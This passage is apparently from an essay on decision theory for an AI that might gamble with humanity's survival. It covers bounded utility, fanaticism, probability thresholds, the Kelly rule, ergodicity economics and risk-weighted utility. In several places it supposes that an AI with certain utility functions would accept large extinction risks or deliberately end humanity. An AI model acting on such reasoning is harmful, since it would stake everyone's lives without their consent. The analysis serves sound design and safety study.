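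The same AI is almost indifferent to risk when lives are short. It accepts the doubling bet at a 51% chance of survival and the long-life bet at 5.2%, barely more than the 50% and 2.9% that an AI maximising expected life-years requires. A ceiling installed to prevent the AI from gambling with humanity would therefore still let it accept a 94% risk of extinction in the long-life bet. The AI would demand much better odds there only if its utility curved more sharply over the first few hundred years, which can happen with or without a ceiling.

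At the other end, its caution is hard to defend. Suppose humanity has a 99.99% chance of everyone living a million years and a 0.01% chance of extinction. This AI would exchange that prospect for a guarantee of about 9,200 years, giving up 99% of everyone's life to remove a risk of one in 10,000. Most of us ignore risks of that size when we choose how to travel, so the trade is hard to call prudent, even though extinction would be a total loss.

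Beckstead and Thomas give an example with no small probabilities. One gamble on a fair coin gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble extends the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years and the misery by one second. If ten billion years already bring utility close enough to its ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

They also describe a mechanism that has a 10% chance of going off and saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, but 1% of the times it goes off, it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each change looks clearly worth making. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent must sometimes prefer the original mechanism to the final one, and so must either reject at least one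 of the improvements or give up transitivity.

Whoever designs the function also has to decide where the ceiling lies and how quickly utility approaches it. I chose 1,000 years above because it makes the sums easy. With 100,000 years instead, an AI sure of 10,000 years could accept a 90% risk of extinction rather than a 0.0045% risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow either number. Choosing one means deciding how much the hundred-thousandth year of a life is worth, and nobody has any experience to base that decision on.

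The effect of a ceiling also depends on what it applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that if the ceiling limits the value of the whole universe, humanity may contribute such a small part of the total that each unit it adds is worth almost as much as the last. An AI with this kind of ceiling would then treat humanity's future almost as if there were no ceiling.

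A ceiling on the difference humanity makes would make the AI cautious again, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. One is that if good outcomes have a ceiling but bad ones have no floor, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. The AI may then conclude that extinction is safer, which could give it a reason to end humanity.

### The case for fanaticism

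Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the reckless option is the most plausible. He defines *fanaticism* as the claim that, for any guaranteed amount of value and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the guarantee. In his opening example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research that has a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. A fanatic would fund the research even if the chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

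Wilkinson knows that most people find this absurd, but he doubts their intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. He cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a one-in-a-trillion chance doesn't matter is poor evidence that it doesn't.

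This is a fair point, but it also weakens one of his own arguments. He uses a chain much like the devil's, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, and appeals to the intuition that every step is an improvement. People who dismiss long shots because they treat small probabilities as zero would also ignore the small risk added at each step, so each step would seem like an improvement to them even if it were a bad trade.

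Wilkinson concedes that someone could reject a step in the chain and think little is lost by doing so. He thinks a dilemma about scale is harder to escape. Suppose a tiny chance of a prize, however large, is never better than some sure amount of value. If some prize at the same tiny probability beats a smaller sure amount, then multiplying all the values by the same number can reverse the ranking. If no prize beats any sure amount, however small, the view has a different problem, because there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that the slightest benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any prize at the lower one.

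The bounded function above has the problem with scale. An AI using it accepts a bet that turns 40 years into 1,400 at a 5.2% chance of survival. With both lifespans multiplied by 250, the bet turns 10,000 years into 350,000, and the AI requires a 99.995% chance. Wilkinson thinks such a change makes sense for money, since a first dollar can be worth more to someone than their hundredth dollar, but not for moral value, since a unit of value is always worth the same. Someone can accept that units of value are equal and still reject his conclusion, like the people in Zhao's disease example who prefer the safe response. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude "pure" risk aversion. The dispute is about whether it is rational, so Wilkinson cannot settle it by pointing out that units of value are equal.

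Wilkinson's other objections concern facts that seem irrelevant to the choice. If adding the same amount of value to every outcome can change how an agent ranks gambles, the ranking may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. An AI might then have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to risk humanity's future. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often rank gambles one way even though they already know they would rank them differently if they learned more.

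Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the first objection with a galaxy that we cannot influence but that has a chance of containing many good lives. A timid agent may decline to create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, just because of how that chance combines with what it can do here. This is a real drawback. An AI could avoid it by considering only the difference its choice makes, but it would have to accept the other problems with that approach.

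The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and too briefly for such long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and that if all of them are fanatics, some of their long shots will eventually succeed. That is a reasonable answer for donors, but not for an AI that takes extinction bets, because the first bet it loses ends humanity and leaves no later bets to win.

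Fanaticism also applies to bad outcomes. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it so that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatical AI might therefore refuse the long-life bet because winning would slightly raise the chance of vast suffering, or it might destroy humanity to reduce that chance. Its choices would depend on whichever remote possibility had the largest stakes, so nobody could predict them from the ordinary odds of survival.

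### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people would rather tell the AI to ignore possibilities below some probability, say 1 in 100,000. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St Petersburg paradox, suggested something similar in a 1714 letter, and Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of it more recently. The rule would stop the AI from giving up a good future for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a better one.

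An AI that ignores very small risks can accept a long series of them that together make extinction likely. Suppose each offer gives everyone alive one extra minute but carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. For people with 40 years left, that risk reduces expected life by 21 minutes, so an AI maximising expected life-years refuses. An AI that ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 treats the risk as zero and accepts every time. After a million offers, each person stands to gain less than two years, and humanity has a 63% chance of extinction.

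The obvious fix is to have the AI judge the whole chain at once. It can do this in the Lifespan Dilemma because the outcome isn't decided until the end. But if it ignores only prizes whose overall probability is below 1 in 100,000, it will still accept about 11.3 million of the trader's offers, reducing the chance of survival to just above that figure. The rule stops it from accepting the remaining 2.29 billion, but this makes little difference because almost all of the chance of survival has already been lost.

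A limit on the total risk the AI may ever impose would work better. With a limit of 1%, it could accept about 10,000 risks of one in a million, and if it took one every second, it would have to stop within three hours. Someone would still have to choose the limit and decide whether it covers risks that people or earlier AIs have already taken. The limit would also lead to timidity again, because an AI that had reached it would refuse a one-in-a-million risk however large the benefit.

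Beckstead and Thomas find a more basic flaw in the rule. Any outcome has a tiny probability if it is described in enough detail. "Ten happy years" might have a probability of one half, but the probability of each exact way of spending those years is far below the threshold. An AI following the rule could therefore ignore every outcome or none, depending on how finely it described the future.

They repair this by having the agent disregard only the best outcomes, if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and the worst outcomes, if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. The agent uses these outcomes only to break ties. The repaired rule no longer depends on how one describes the outcomes, but it absurdly implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even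 if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent.

Smith defends a threshold by arguing that no real agent can calculate with unlimited precision, so a decision rule must allow some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would then need a margin of error too. If an agent may ignore any probability below 1 in 100,000, it may ignore any below 2 in 100,000, and so on until it may ignore them all. Limited precision is a good reason to round off when nothing depends on the difference, but here eight billion lives could depend on it.

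### A sure utopia or a chance of something better

Nobody will ever be offered a tower of tens, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a less exotic case. In their *common-sense utopia*, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. In a summary of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future humanity could achieve and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years.

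Their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, as most people's surely would, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. One reason is that a future can look ideal and still have a terrible flaw, just as slave-owning societies looked ideal to many of their members. Perhaps people in the utopia will mistreat digital minds, or settle for a small population when a larger one would be far better.

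They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand reaches 0.48. A society that does well on four factors can still lose nearly all the value by doing badly on the fifth.

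Moorhouse and MacAskill's other reason is the size of the reachable universe. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value increases in proportion to the resources people use well, a flourishing civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, and the common-sense utopia, which stays within our solar system, would achieve even less. An AI that valued the future in this way would give up that utopia for a 1 in 20 billion chance of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views can seem fanatical, and discuss a version of the choice in which the chance of success is 0.001%.

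The argument from hidden flaws is not enough to show that the utopia has less than a tenth of the value of the best future. They define one future as twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as a guarantee of the second. Saying that the utopia has less than a tenth of the value therefore just means that a 10% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the utopia. Someone may agree that the utopia has grave flaws, and that a far better world is possible, without thinking that world worth a 90% risk of extinction. On this definition, that person's reluctance to gamble is itself evidence that the utopia has more than a tenth of the value.

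The date of the extinction also matters. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble, everyone alive today could live out an ordinary life before the extinction, whereas the long-life bet kills the losers at once. Someone with a person-affecting view might accept their gamble fairly readily but refuse a bet with the same odds that put living people at risk.

An AI unsure whether value has a ceiling might average across the possible views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally likely ones. The utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on the view that value has no limit, and 0.8 on each of the two views with a ceiling. The average is about 0.53, so the AI would give up the utopia only for a slightly better than even chance of the best future. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill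 consider arbitrary. The methods of comparison they find more plausible give that difference more weight on the unlimited view.

They test the methods on two options. The safer one has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The more ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One method strongly favours the safer option, another slightly favours it, and a third strongly favours the ambitious one, so an AI could know all the probabilities and still not know which option to choose.

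Beckstead and Thomas prove a related result about an AI that maximises expected utility and gives some credence to several theories that do the same. If the AI never goes against a ranking that all the theories share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The sum has no ceiling if even one of the theories has none. For instance, the AI might give the bounded function above a weight of 0.999 and add 0.001 for every thousand years of life. If it were sure of 10,000 years per person, it would then risk them for a 9.2% chance of survival for ten million years. With the bounded function alone, it would need a 99.995% chance to take the bet.

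The AI could avoid this by acting only on the theory it thinks most likely. It would then have to ignore even a theory it thought 49% likely to be true, including any objection to the bet that follows from it.

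## The Kelly rule and a stake that cannot be divided

The Kelly rule gives the fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each bet to make it grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. A gambler who follows the rule never stakes everything unless they are certain to win, so it looks like a ready-made safeguard against an AI that might gamble with humanity's survival.

### How much to stake

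John Kelly, who worked on communication theory at Bell Labs, derived the rule while looking for a way to measure what a noisy line is worth to its user. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open at the original odds. If the wire is perfect, the gambler should stake everything every time. Staking everything still maximises expected money when the wire is sometimes wrong, but Kelly thought this would be little comfort, because anyone who kept doing it would go broke with probability 1.

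Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their money on each even-money bet and wins with probability *p*. A win multiplies their money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Taking logarithms turns this long product into a sum, and over many bets the share of wins settles close to *p*. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, therefore settles close to

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

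Growth is fastest where the slope of *G* is zero, which happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of their money, and one with a 51% chance should stake 2%. A gambler with a chance of 50% or less should stake nothing.

In the next table, a gambler starts with $1 and makes 100 bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. The middle column shows how much the gambler ends up with after exactly 60 wins, the most likely number.

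| Fraction staked | After 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 40% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 50% | $0.03 | $13,800 |
| 100% | $0 | $83 million |

Staking twice the Kelly fraction turns steady growth into a slow loss, even though every bet is favourable and the expected amount keeps rising.

As *f* approaches 1, ln(1 − *f*) falls without limit, so any chance of losing eventually outweighs whatever the gambler could win by staking more. Larger prizes do not change this. If a winning bet pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked, the best fraction is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*, which approaches *p* as *b* grows. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning a very large prize should still keep about 40% of their money.

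### Kelly bets on technology

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he did not want to halt work on large language models. He wrote that he constantly thought about the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who opposed nuclear power. They were certain they were saving the world, but he thought they had forced it to burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause the climate crisis. He also proposed a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02.

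The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same year that he agreed about nuclear power but not about AI, and he used the Kelly rule to explain the difference. His example was a gambler who can guess coin flips correctly 75% of the time. Under Kelly's formula, this gambler should stake half their money on each flip. A gambler who stakes all of it every time has a 76% chance of being broke after five flips. Alexander concluded that nobody should bet everything at once, however good the bet.

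He argued that science and technology are very good bets. Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer all did harm, but society mostly recovered, and the gains from other inventions far outweighed the losses. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is different because it stakes everything. Suppose humanity tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of turning out badly. Some people die in accidents and everyone else prospers. But if each technology instead had an even chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

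Alexander allowed that humanity might sometimes take such a risk. He supposed that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001% chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he found the idea of a world that never attempts AI depressing. These concessions are sensible, but he could not have derived them from the Kelly rule. When the whole stake is at risk, the logarithm of what remains after a loss is minus infinity. Multiplying that by one in a hundred billion still gives minus infinity, so the rule would forbid the vaccination as well as Aaronson's 2% risk.

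One objection readers raised was that refusing a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet, because people can develop a technology gradually but can't gradually impose a complete ban. Refusal can indeed expose everyone to danger if the technology would have prevented another catastrophe. But a ban is not itself a stake that someone loses when the bet goes wrong, and people can lift it later.

Another reader thought Kelly's rule supported the opposite conclusion. AI research consists of many separate projects, the reader argued, so humanity can start with small ones and expand if they go well. This is good advice as long as the failure of a small project does only a small amount of damage. But the fraction in Kelly's formula is how much humanity would lose, rather than how much it spends. A laboratory with a thousandth of the world's research budget still stakes the whole species if its failure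 could kill everyone.

A third objection was that AI might do far more than double humanity's wealth. A larger prize justifies a gambler in staking a larger share of their wealth, but never a share greater than the probability of winning. But humanity cannot choose to risk only 60% of itself when the technology threatens everyone.

In his follow-up post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that his Faust parameter was a risk he might accept, not a forecast. His forecast was also about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Anyone who counts extinction as infinitely bad cannot weigh these two probabilities against each other as he did.

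### Two reasons to follow the rule

Several of Alexander's readers had a more basic objection, that the rule is right only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time and accept that they will probably end up with nothing. Other readers replied that the rule has nothing to do with utility. Both groups had a point, because there are two arguments for the rule.

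If money has logarithmic utility, each doubling is worth the same, and the Kelly fraction maximises expected utility even for a gambler who bets only once. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in his answer to the St Petersburg paradox, and it is a fair approximation for someone who lives off their savings.

Logarithmic utility is a poor approximation when wealth is near zero. The online essay *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* points out that it makes bankruptcy infinitely bad, although a young doctor who goes broke still has a career ahead and a family to fall back on. In the essay's example, a game with a 75% chance of winning, the Kelly gambler stakes half their wealth. If we add 20% to that wealth to represent future earnings, the best stake rises to 60% of what they have now. If future earnings are larger than present savings, it rises to 100%, which is what the author would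 stake.

The second argument is Kelly's own. He wrote that his gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth for reasons that have "nothing to do with" the value the gambler attaches to money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. In an endless game, the Kelly gambler will therefore eventually move ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

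Kelly conceded that this argument has limits. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being rich compared with being broke. He also described a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected return, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet the next week. Kelly wrote that the theory requires "the possibility of reinvestment of profits" and control over how much to bet.

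### Whether ending up ahead is enough

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that a Kelly investor is "virtually certain" to end up richer than others in a long enough series of bets, but denied that this makes the strategy best for everyone. For an investor whose utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root, the Kelly strategy is worse than another fixed strategy over any number of bets, and more bets do not make it a better approximation to the best strategy.

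The 60% bet shows how both claims can be true. An investor with square-root utility does best by staking about 38% each time, while the Kelly investor stakes 20%. The probability that the Kelly investor is ahead is about 82% after 100 bets and about 99.9% after 1,000. But in the few histories with unusually many wins, the square-root investor becomes so much richer that their strategy has the higher expected utility by their own standard, about 100 times as high after 1,000 bets. Given what they want, they are right to bet this way even though they will almost certainly finish behind.

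Samuelson made the same concession in a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011). He accepted that someone who maximises "mean log of wealth" will very probably beat him if they play for long enough, but replied that he was acting on his own tastes for risk. Ross (1999) pointed out that insisting on the Kelly strategy for everyone means calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational.

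William Ziemba, a mathematician who has spent decades studying and using Kelly strategies, accepts these points. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) describes 1,000 simulated gamblers who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an average return of 14%. The median Kelly gambler finished with about $17,000, and one in six multiplied their money more than a hundredfold. The unluckiest finished with $18. Many practitioners therefore stake half the Kelly amount or less, giving up some growth for more safety. Ziemba defends the rule as working well for people who want long-run growth and understand the risks, a much weaker claim than the one Samuelson attacked.

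*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026; this Samuelson is Larry, not Paul) explains why the two sides disagree so persistently. It studies people who choose a strategy once and keep it for a very long period. Kelly's investor optimises for the typical mix of good and bad results. Most other expected utility maximisers choose as if some untypical mix were going to occur, because its outcomes are so good or so bad that they dominate the calculation, however unlikely they become.

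In the 60% bet, the square-root investor stakes 38%, which is what the Kelly rule gives for someone who expects to win 69% of the time. A more cautious investor, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, stakes about 10%, as if they followed Kelly and expected to win 55% of the time. Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is reasonable to let such unlikely events govern one's choices. They suggest that their model could describe a population with random growth, where ruin means extinction. But in the model each period multiplies the population by a positive number, so it can dwindle but cannot vanish in a single step, the way humanity would if an AI lost a bet on human survival.

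### The ergodicity argument

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to rescue the long-run argument by rejecting expected utility theory altogether. His example is a coin that increases a person's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a person who keeps playing loses about 5% a toss in the long run. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, but a person who gets 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

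Physicists call a quantity *ergodic* if its average over time equals its average over all the ways things could go. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that economists wrongly use the average over possible outcomes for people who live through only one history. He writes that taking an expected value amounts to pooling and sharing among many copies of oneself, but nobody can collect winnings from their copies. He proposes that people instead maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. This gives the same answers as logarithmic utility when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and the same answers as maximising expected money when they are fixed sums.

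Peters therefore predicts that the same person will be bold when gambling for fixed sums and cautious when gambling for percentages of their wealth. Neuroscientists in Copenhagen tested this by giving people about $150 and having them make 312 choices between gambles of the first kind and 312 between gambles of the second. They report in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* that people's choices fitted a roughly linear utility function for fixed sums and a roughly logarithmic one for percentages.

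Economists have criticised Peters's approach harshly. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, argued that he misunderstood the theory he wanted to replace. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compared the two approaches on a standard problem, how to divide savings between a risky asset and a safe one. Under Peters's approach, everyone should hold the same share of the risky asset. Under expected utility theory, the share depends on how risk-averse the investor is, and it matches Peters's only for logarithmic utility. Toda also complains that the programme offers no solution for someone who earns a wage, spends some of it and saves for retirement, and concludes that it makes too few testable predictions to count as science.

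That charge goes too far. Toda describes the savings problem as one testable prediction, and the Copenhagen experiment tested another. But the experiment can only show how people bet, not that someone with a different attitude to risk is making a mistake. Even if expected value is a poor guide to any single history, the growth rate of that history need not be the only thing worth caring about. Samuelson's investor can accept every fact in Peters's argument and still stake 38%. The argument also assumes a long series of bets, which an AI facing a single extinction bet does not have.

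### When everyone is the stake

An extinction bet fails Kelly's second requirement, because the AI cannot choose how much to bet and *f* is fixed at 1. Ziemba writes that a Kelly gambler whose money comes in whole units should round each stake down, so they always keep at least one unit and stop betting when only one is left. Humanity has only one unit, so under this version of the rule it would never bet.

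An AI could still use the first argument for the rule and take utility to be the logarithm of the years people have left. In the long-life bet, refusing gives a utility of ln 40, or about 3.7. Accepting gives an expected utility of *p* ln 1,400 + (1 − *p*) ln 0, which is minus infinity for every *p* below 1. The AI would refuse even if the chance of survival were 99.9999% and the prize were a million years.

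Refusing a bet that risks extinction also has an expected utility of minus infinity, because the status quo carries some risk of extinction too. The rule therefore gives the AI no reason to accept or refuse any such bet. Suppose that a defence system would cut the risk from asteroids from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The AI could not tell whether to build it, since both options would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

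A designer might tell the AI to minimise the risk of extinction and consider everything else only to break ties. The AI would then build the asteroid defence, but it would also shorten everyone's remaining life from 40 years to one if that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Hardly anyone would want that trade.

### Removing the infinity

The obvious repair is to add a constant inside the logarithm so that zero years no longer gives minus infinity. Let utility be ln(1 + *L*/*c*), where *L* is the number of years people have left and *c* is some number of years. Extinction then has a utility of 0. Lives much longer than *c* have almost logarithmic utility, and lives much shorter than *c* have utility nearly proportional to their length. The AI breaks even in the long-life bet when

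*p* = ln(1 + 40/*c*) ÷ ln(1 + 1,400/*c*).

With *c* at 10 years, this is ln 5 ÷ ln 141, or about 33%, so the AI accepts a 67% risk of extinction. The following figures are illustrative calculations, not results from the literature.

| Constant *c* | Risk tolerated in the long-life bet | Risk tolerated in the doubling bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 96% | 49% |
| 100 years | 88% | 43% |
| 10 years | 67% | 27% |
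| 1 year | 49% | 15% |
| 1 day | 27% | 7% |
| 1 second | 15% | 3% |

The AI should accept a 50% risk of killing everyone if *c* = 10 years but refuse it if *c* = 1 year, and the Kelly rule gives no reason to prefer either value. Even with *c* = 1 second, the AI would accept a 14% risk.

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* adds a constant to wealth to represent what a bankrupt person still has, such as future wages or a relative's spare room. After extinction, nobody has anything left, so there is nothing for the constant to represent.

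The choice of *c* does determine how bad extinction is compared with a very short future. With *c* at one year, leaving everyone a single year to live has about 19% of the utility of leaving them 40, so cutting their lives to one year already does most of the harm that extinction would. With *c* at one day, that single year has about 62% of the utility. A designer who can say which figure is right has already decided how bad extinction is, and could have told the AI directly. The logarithm also has no upper limit, so the AI will accept any risk short of certainty for a large enough prize, as in the Lifespan Dilemma. With *c* at 10 years, it would accept a 99% risk of extinction for lives of about 8 × 10⁷⁰ years.

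### Dividing the stake

Kelly's reasoning becomes useful again when the AI can expose part of humanity and keep the rest out of danger. Suppose people live in ten settlements of equal size, so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each of Alexander's ten technologies has a 50% chance of killing everyone exposed to it. If all of humanity adopts them one after another, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If each settlement adopts a different one, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten die, and on average five survive. If one settlement adopts nothing, these technologies cannot end the species.

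Now suppose that a technology has a 60% chance of doubling the population of any settlement that adopts it and a 40% chance of killing everyone there, and that all settlements exposed in the same round share one result. If the AI wants humanity's population to grow as fast as possible over many such rounds, it should expose two settlements per round, which is the gambler's 20%. Both of Kelly's requirements are met, because survivors can resettle empty places between rounds and the AI decides how many people to expose.

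The same approach applies to a divisible version of the long-life bet. A win adds 34 years for every year staked, so *b* is 34. If the AI treats total life-years as its wealth and the chance of winning is 10%, the best fraction to stake is 0.1 − 0.9/34, or about 7%. At those odds, an AI maximising expected life-years would expose all eight billion people, while a Kelly AI would expose about 590 million. If the Kelly AI could only choose among ten whole settlements, it would round down and expose nobody.

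Those 590 million people would have a 90% chance of dying. An AI that applies the rule to people treats them as interchangeable, as if they were a gambler's dollars. The rule limits the danger to the species but doesn't account for whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk. It is easier to defend when they are volunteers who would otherwise die soon.

The settlements also have to be actually independent of one another. If a trial in one of them has a 10% chance of going wrong, and one failure in a hundred spreads to all the others, the trial carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. A contagious disease could spread this way, as could an AI system that copied itself to computers elsewhere. Adding more settlements would not lower that risk, because a failure that spreads still puts all of humanity at stake.

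## Two forms of risk aversion, and where they lead

A designer can make an AI cautious without using the Kelly rule. The AI could value each extra year of life less than the one before. Alternatively, it could value all years equally but give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Both attitudes count as risk aversion, and in a simple extinction bet they can lead to the same choices. In more complicated bets they lead to different choices, and either can lead an AI to end humanity on purpose if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

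### When later years count for less

Economists often represent the first attitude with a utility function that has *constant relative risk aversion*. If *L* is the number of years people have left, then

*u*(*L*) = *L*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ is at least 0 and, for present purposes, below 1. The larger γ is, the faster extra years lose value. At γ = 0, every year counts equally and the AI is risk-neutral. At γ = 0.26, a value Bostrom uses, adding a year to a life of 1,400 years is worth about 40% as much as adding one to a life of 40 years. At γ = 0.5, which gives the same choices as the square-root utility used earlier, it is worth about 17% as much.

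Because extinction has a utility of 0, the AI is indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it when *p* = (years from refusing / years from winning)^(1 − γ).

| γ | Doubling bet | Long-life bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.9% |
| 0.26 | 60% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 70% |
| 0.97 | 98% | 90% |

These break-even survival chances are based on everyone living for exactly 40, 80 or 1,400 more years. Allowing for variation around each average would change the chances slightly.

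Mild risk aversion rules out modest bets but still allows very dangerous ones if the prize is large. A designer would have to set γ at about 0.97 to make the AI require a 90% chance of survival in the long-life bet. The AI would then refuse to double everyone's remaining years at a 3% risk of extinction.

Only the ratio between lifespans matters to this AI. It treats a chance to turn 40 years into 1,400 the same as an equal chance to turn 10,000 into 350,000, so it avoids the reversals that a ceiling on utility produced when all the lifespans were multiplied. But because its utility has no ceiling, an AI with γ = 0.5 would stake everyone's 40 years on a 1% chance of living a little over 400,000 years. As γ approaches 1, the utility function behaves more like the logarithm, which makes extinction infinitely bad.

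A curved utility function also links an agent's attitudes to small and large risks. The philosopher Lara Buchak discusses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that shows how tight this link is. Suppose a woman would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor she is. If her curved utility function explains this, she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes the theorem as strong evidence that curved utility cannot fully explain how people respond to risk.

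A man with 40 years left to live might turn down a coin flip between losing one year and gaining 1.1 years. Constant relative risk aversion can explain his refusal only if its coefficient, γ, is above about 3.6. But at any γ of 1 or more, death has a utility of minus infinity, so he would also have to refuse a million extra years at a one-in-a-billion risk of immediate death. An AI built to share his caution about single years would refuse any bet that risked extinction, provided that refusing carried no such risk.

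### Giving bad outcomes more weight

As Zhao's disease example showed, people can also dislike risk without thinking that additional gains matter less. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first but would still rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100. Expected utility theory has to represent him as caring less about the second $50, which is false.

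Buchak's alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a bet with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, its value is

*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)].

The agent starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*) instead of by its probability *p*. The *risk function* *r* runs from 0, when the improvement is impossible, to 1, when it is certain. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the improvement in a coin flip has a weight of a quarter, so a coin flip for $100 is worth $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

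An AI with *r*(*p*) = *p*² that values every year equally breaks even in the doubling bet when *p*² × 80 = 40, and in the long-life bet when *p*² × 1,400 = 40. The solutions are 71% and 17%, the same thresholds as for γ = 0.5. In general, *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ gives the same thresholds as γ = 1 − 1/*k* whenever the choice is between a sure lifespan and a bet that leads to either a longer one or extinction. An observer could not tell from such choices alone which kind of risk aversion the AI had.

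The difference shows up when less is at stake. On a coin flip, an AI with *r*(*p*) = *p*² demands a possible gain of at least three years for every year it could lose, whether it stands to lose one year or thirty. So it would refuse the flip between losing one year and gaining 1.1, but would still accept the long-life bet at an 83% risk of extinction. Buchak's rule can explain the man's caution about a single year without making death infinitely bad.

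### A choice that tells them apart

When a bet has more than two outcomes, Buchak's agent starts with the value of the worst one and works upwards. At each step, it adds the improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by *r* applied to the probability of doing at least that well.

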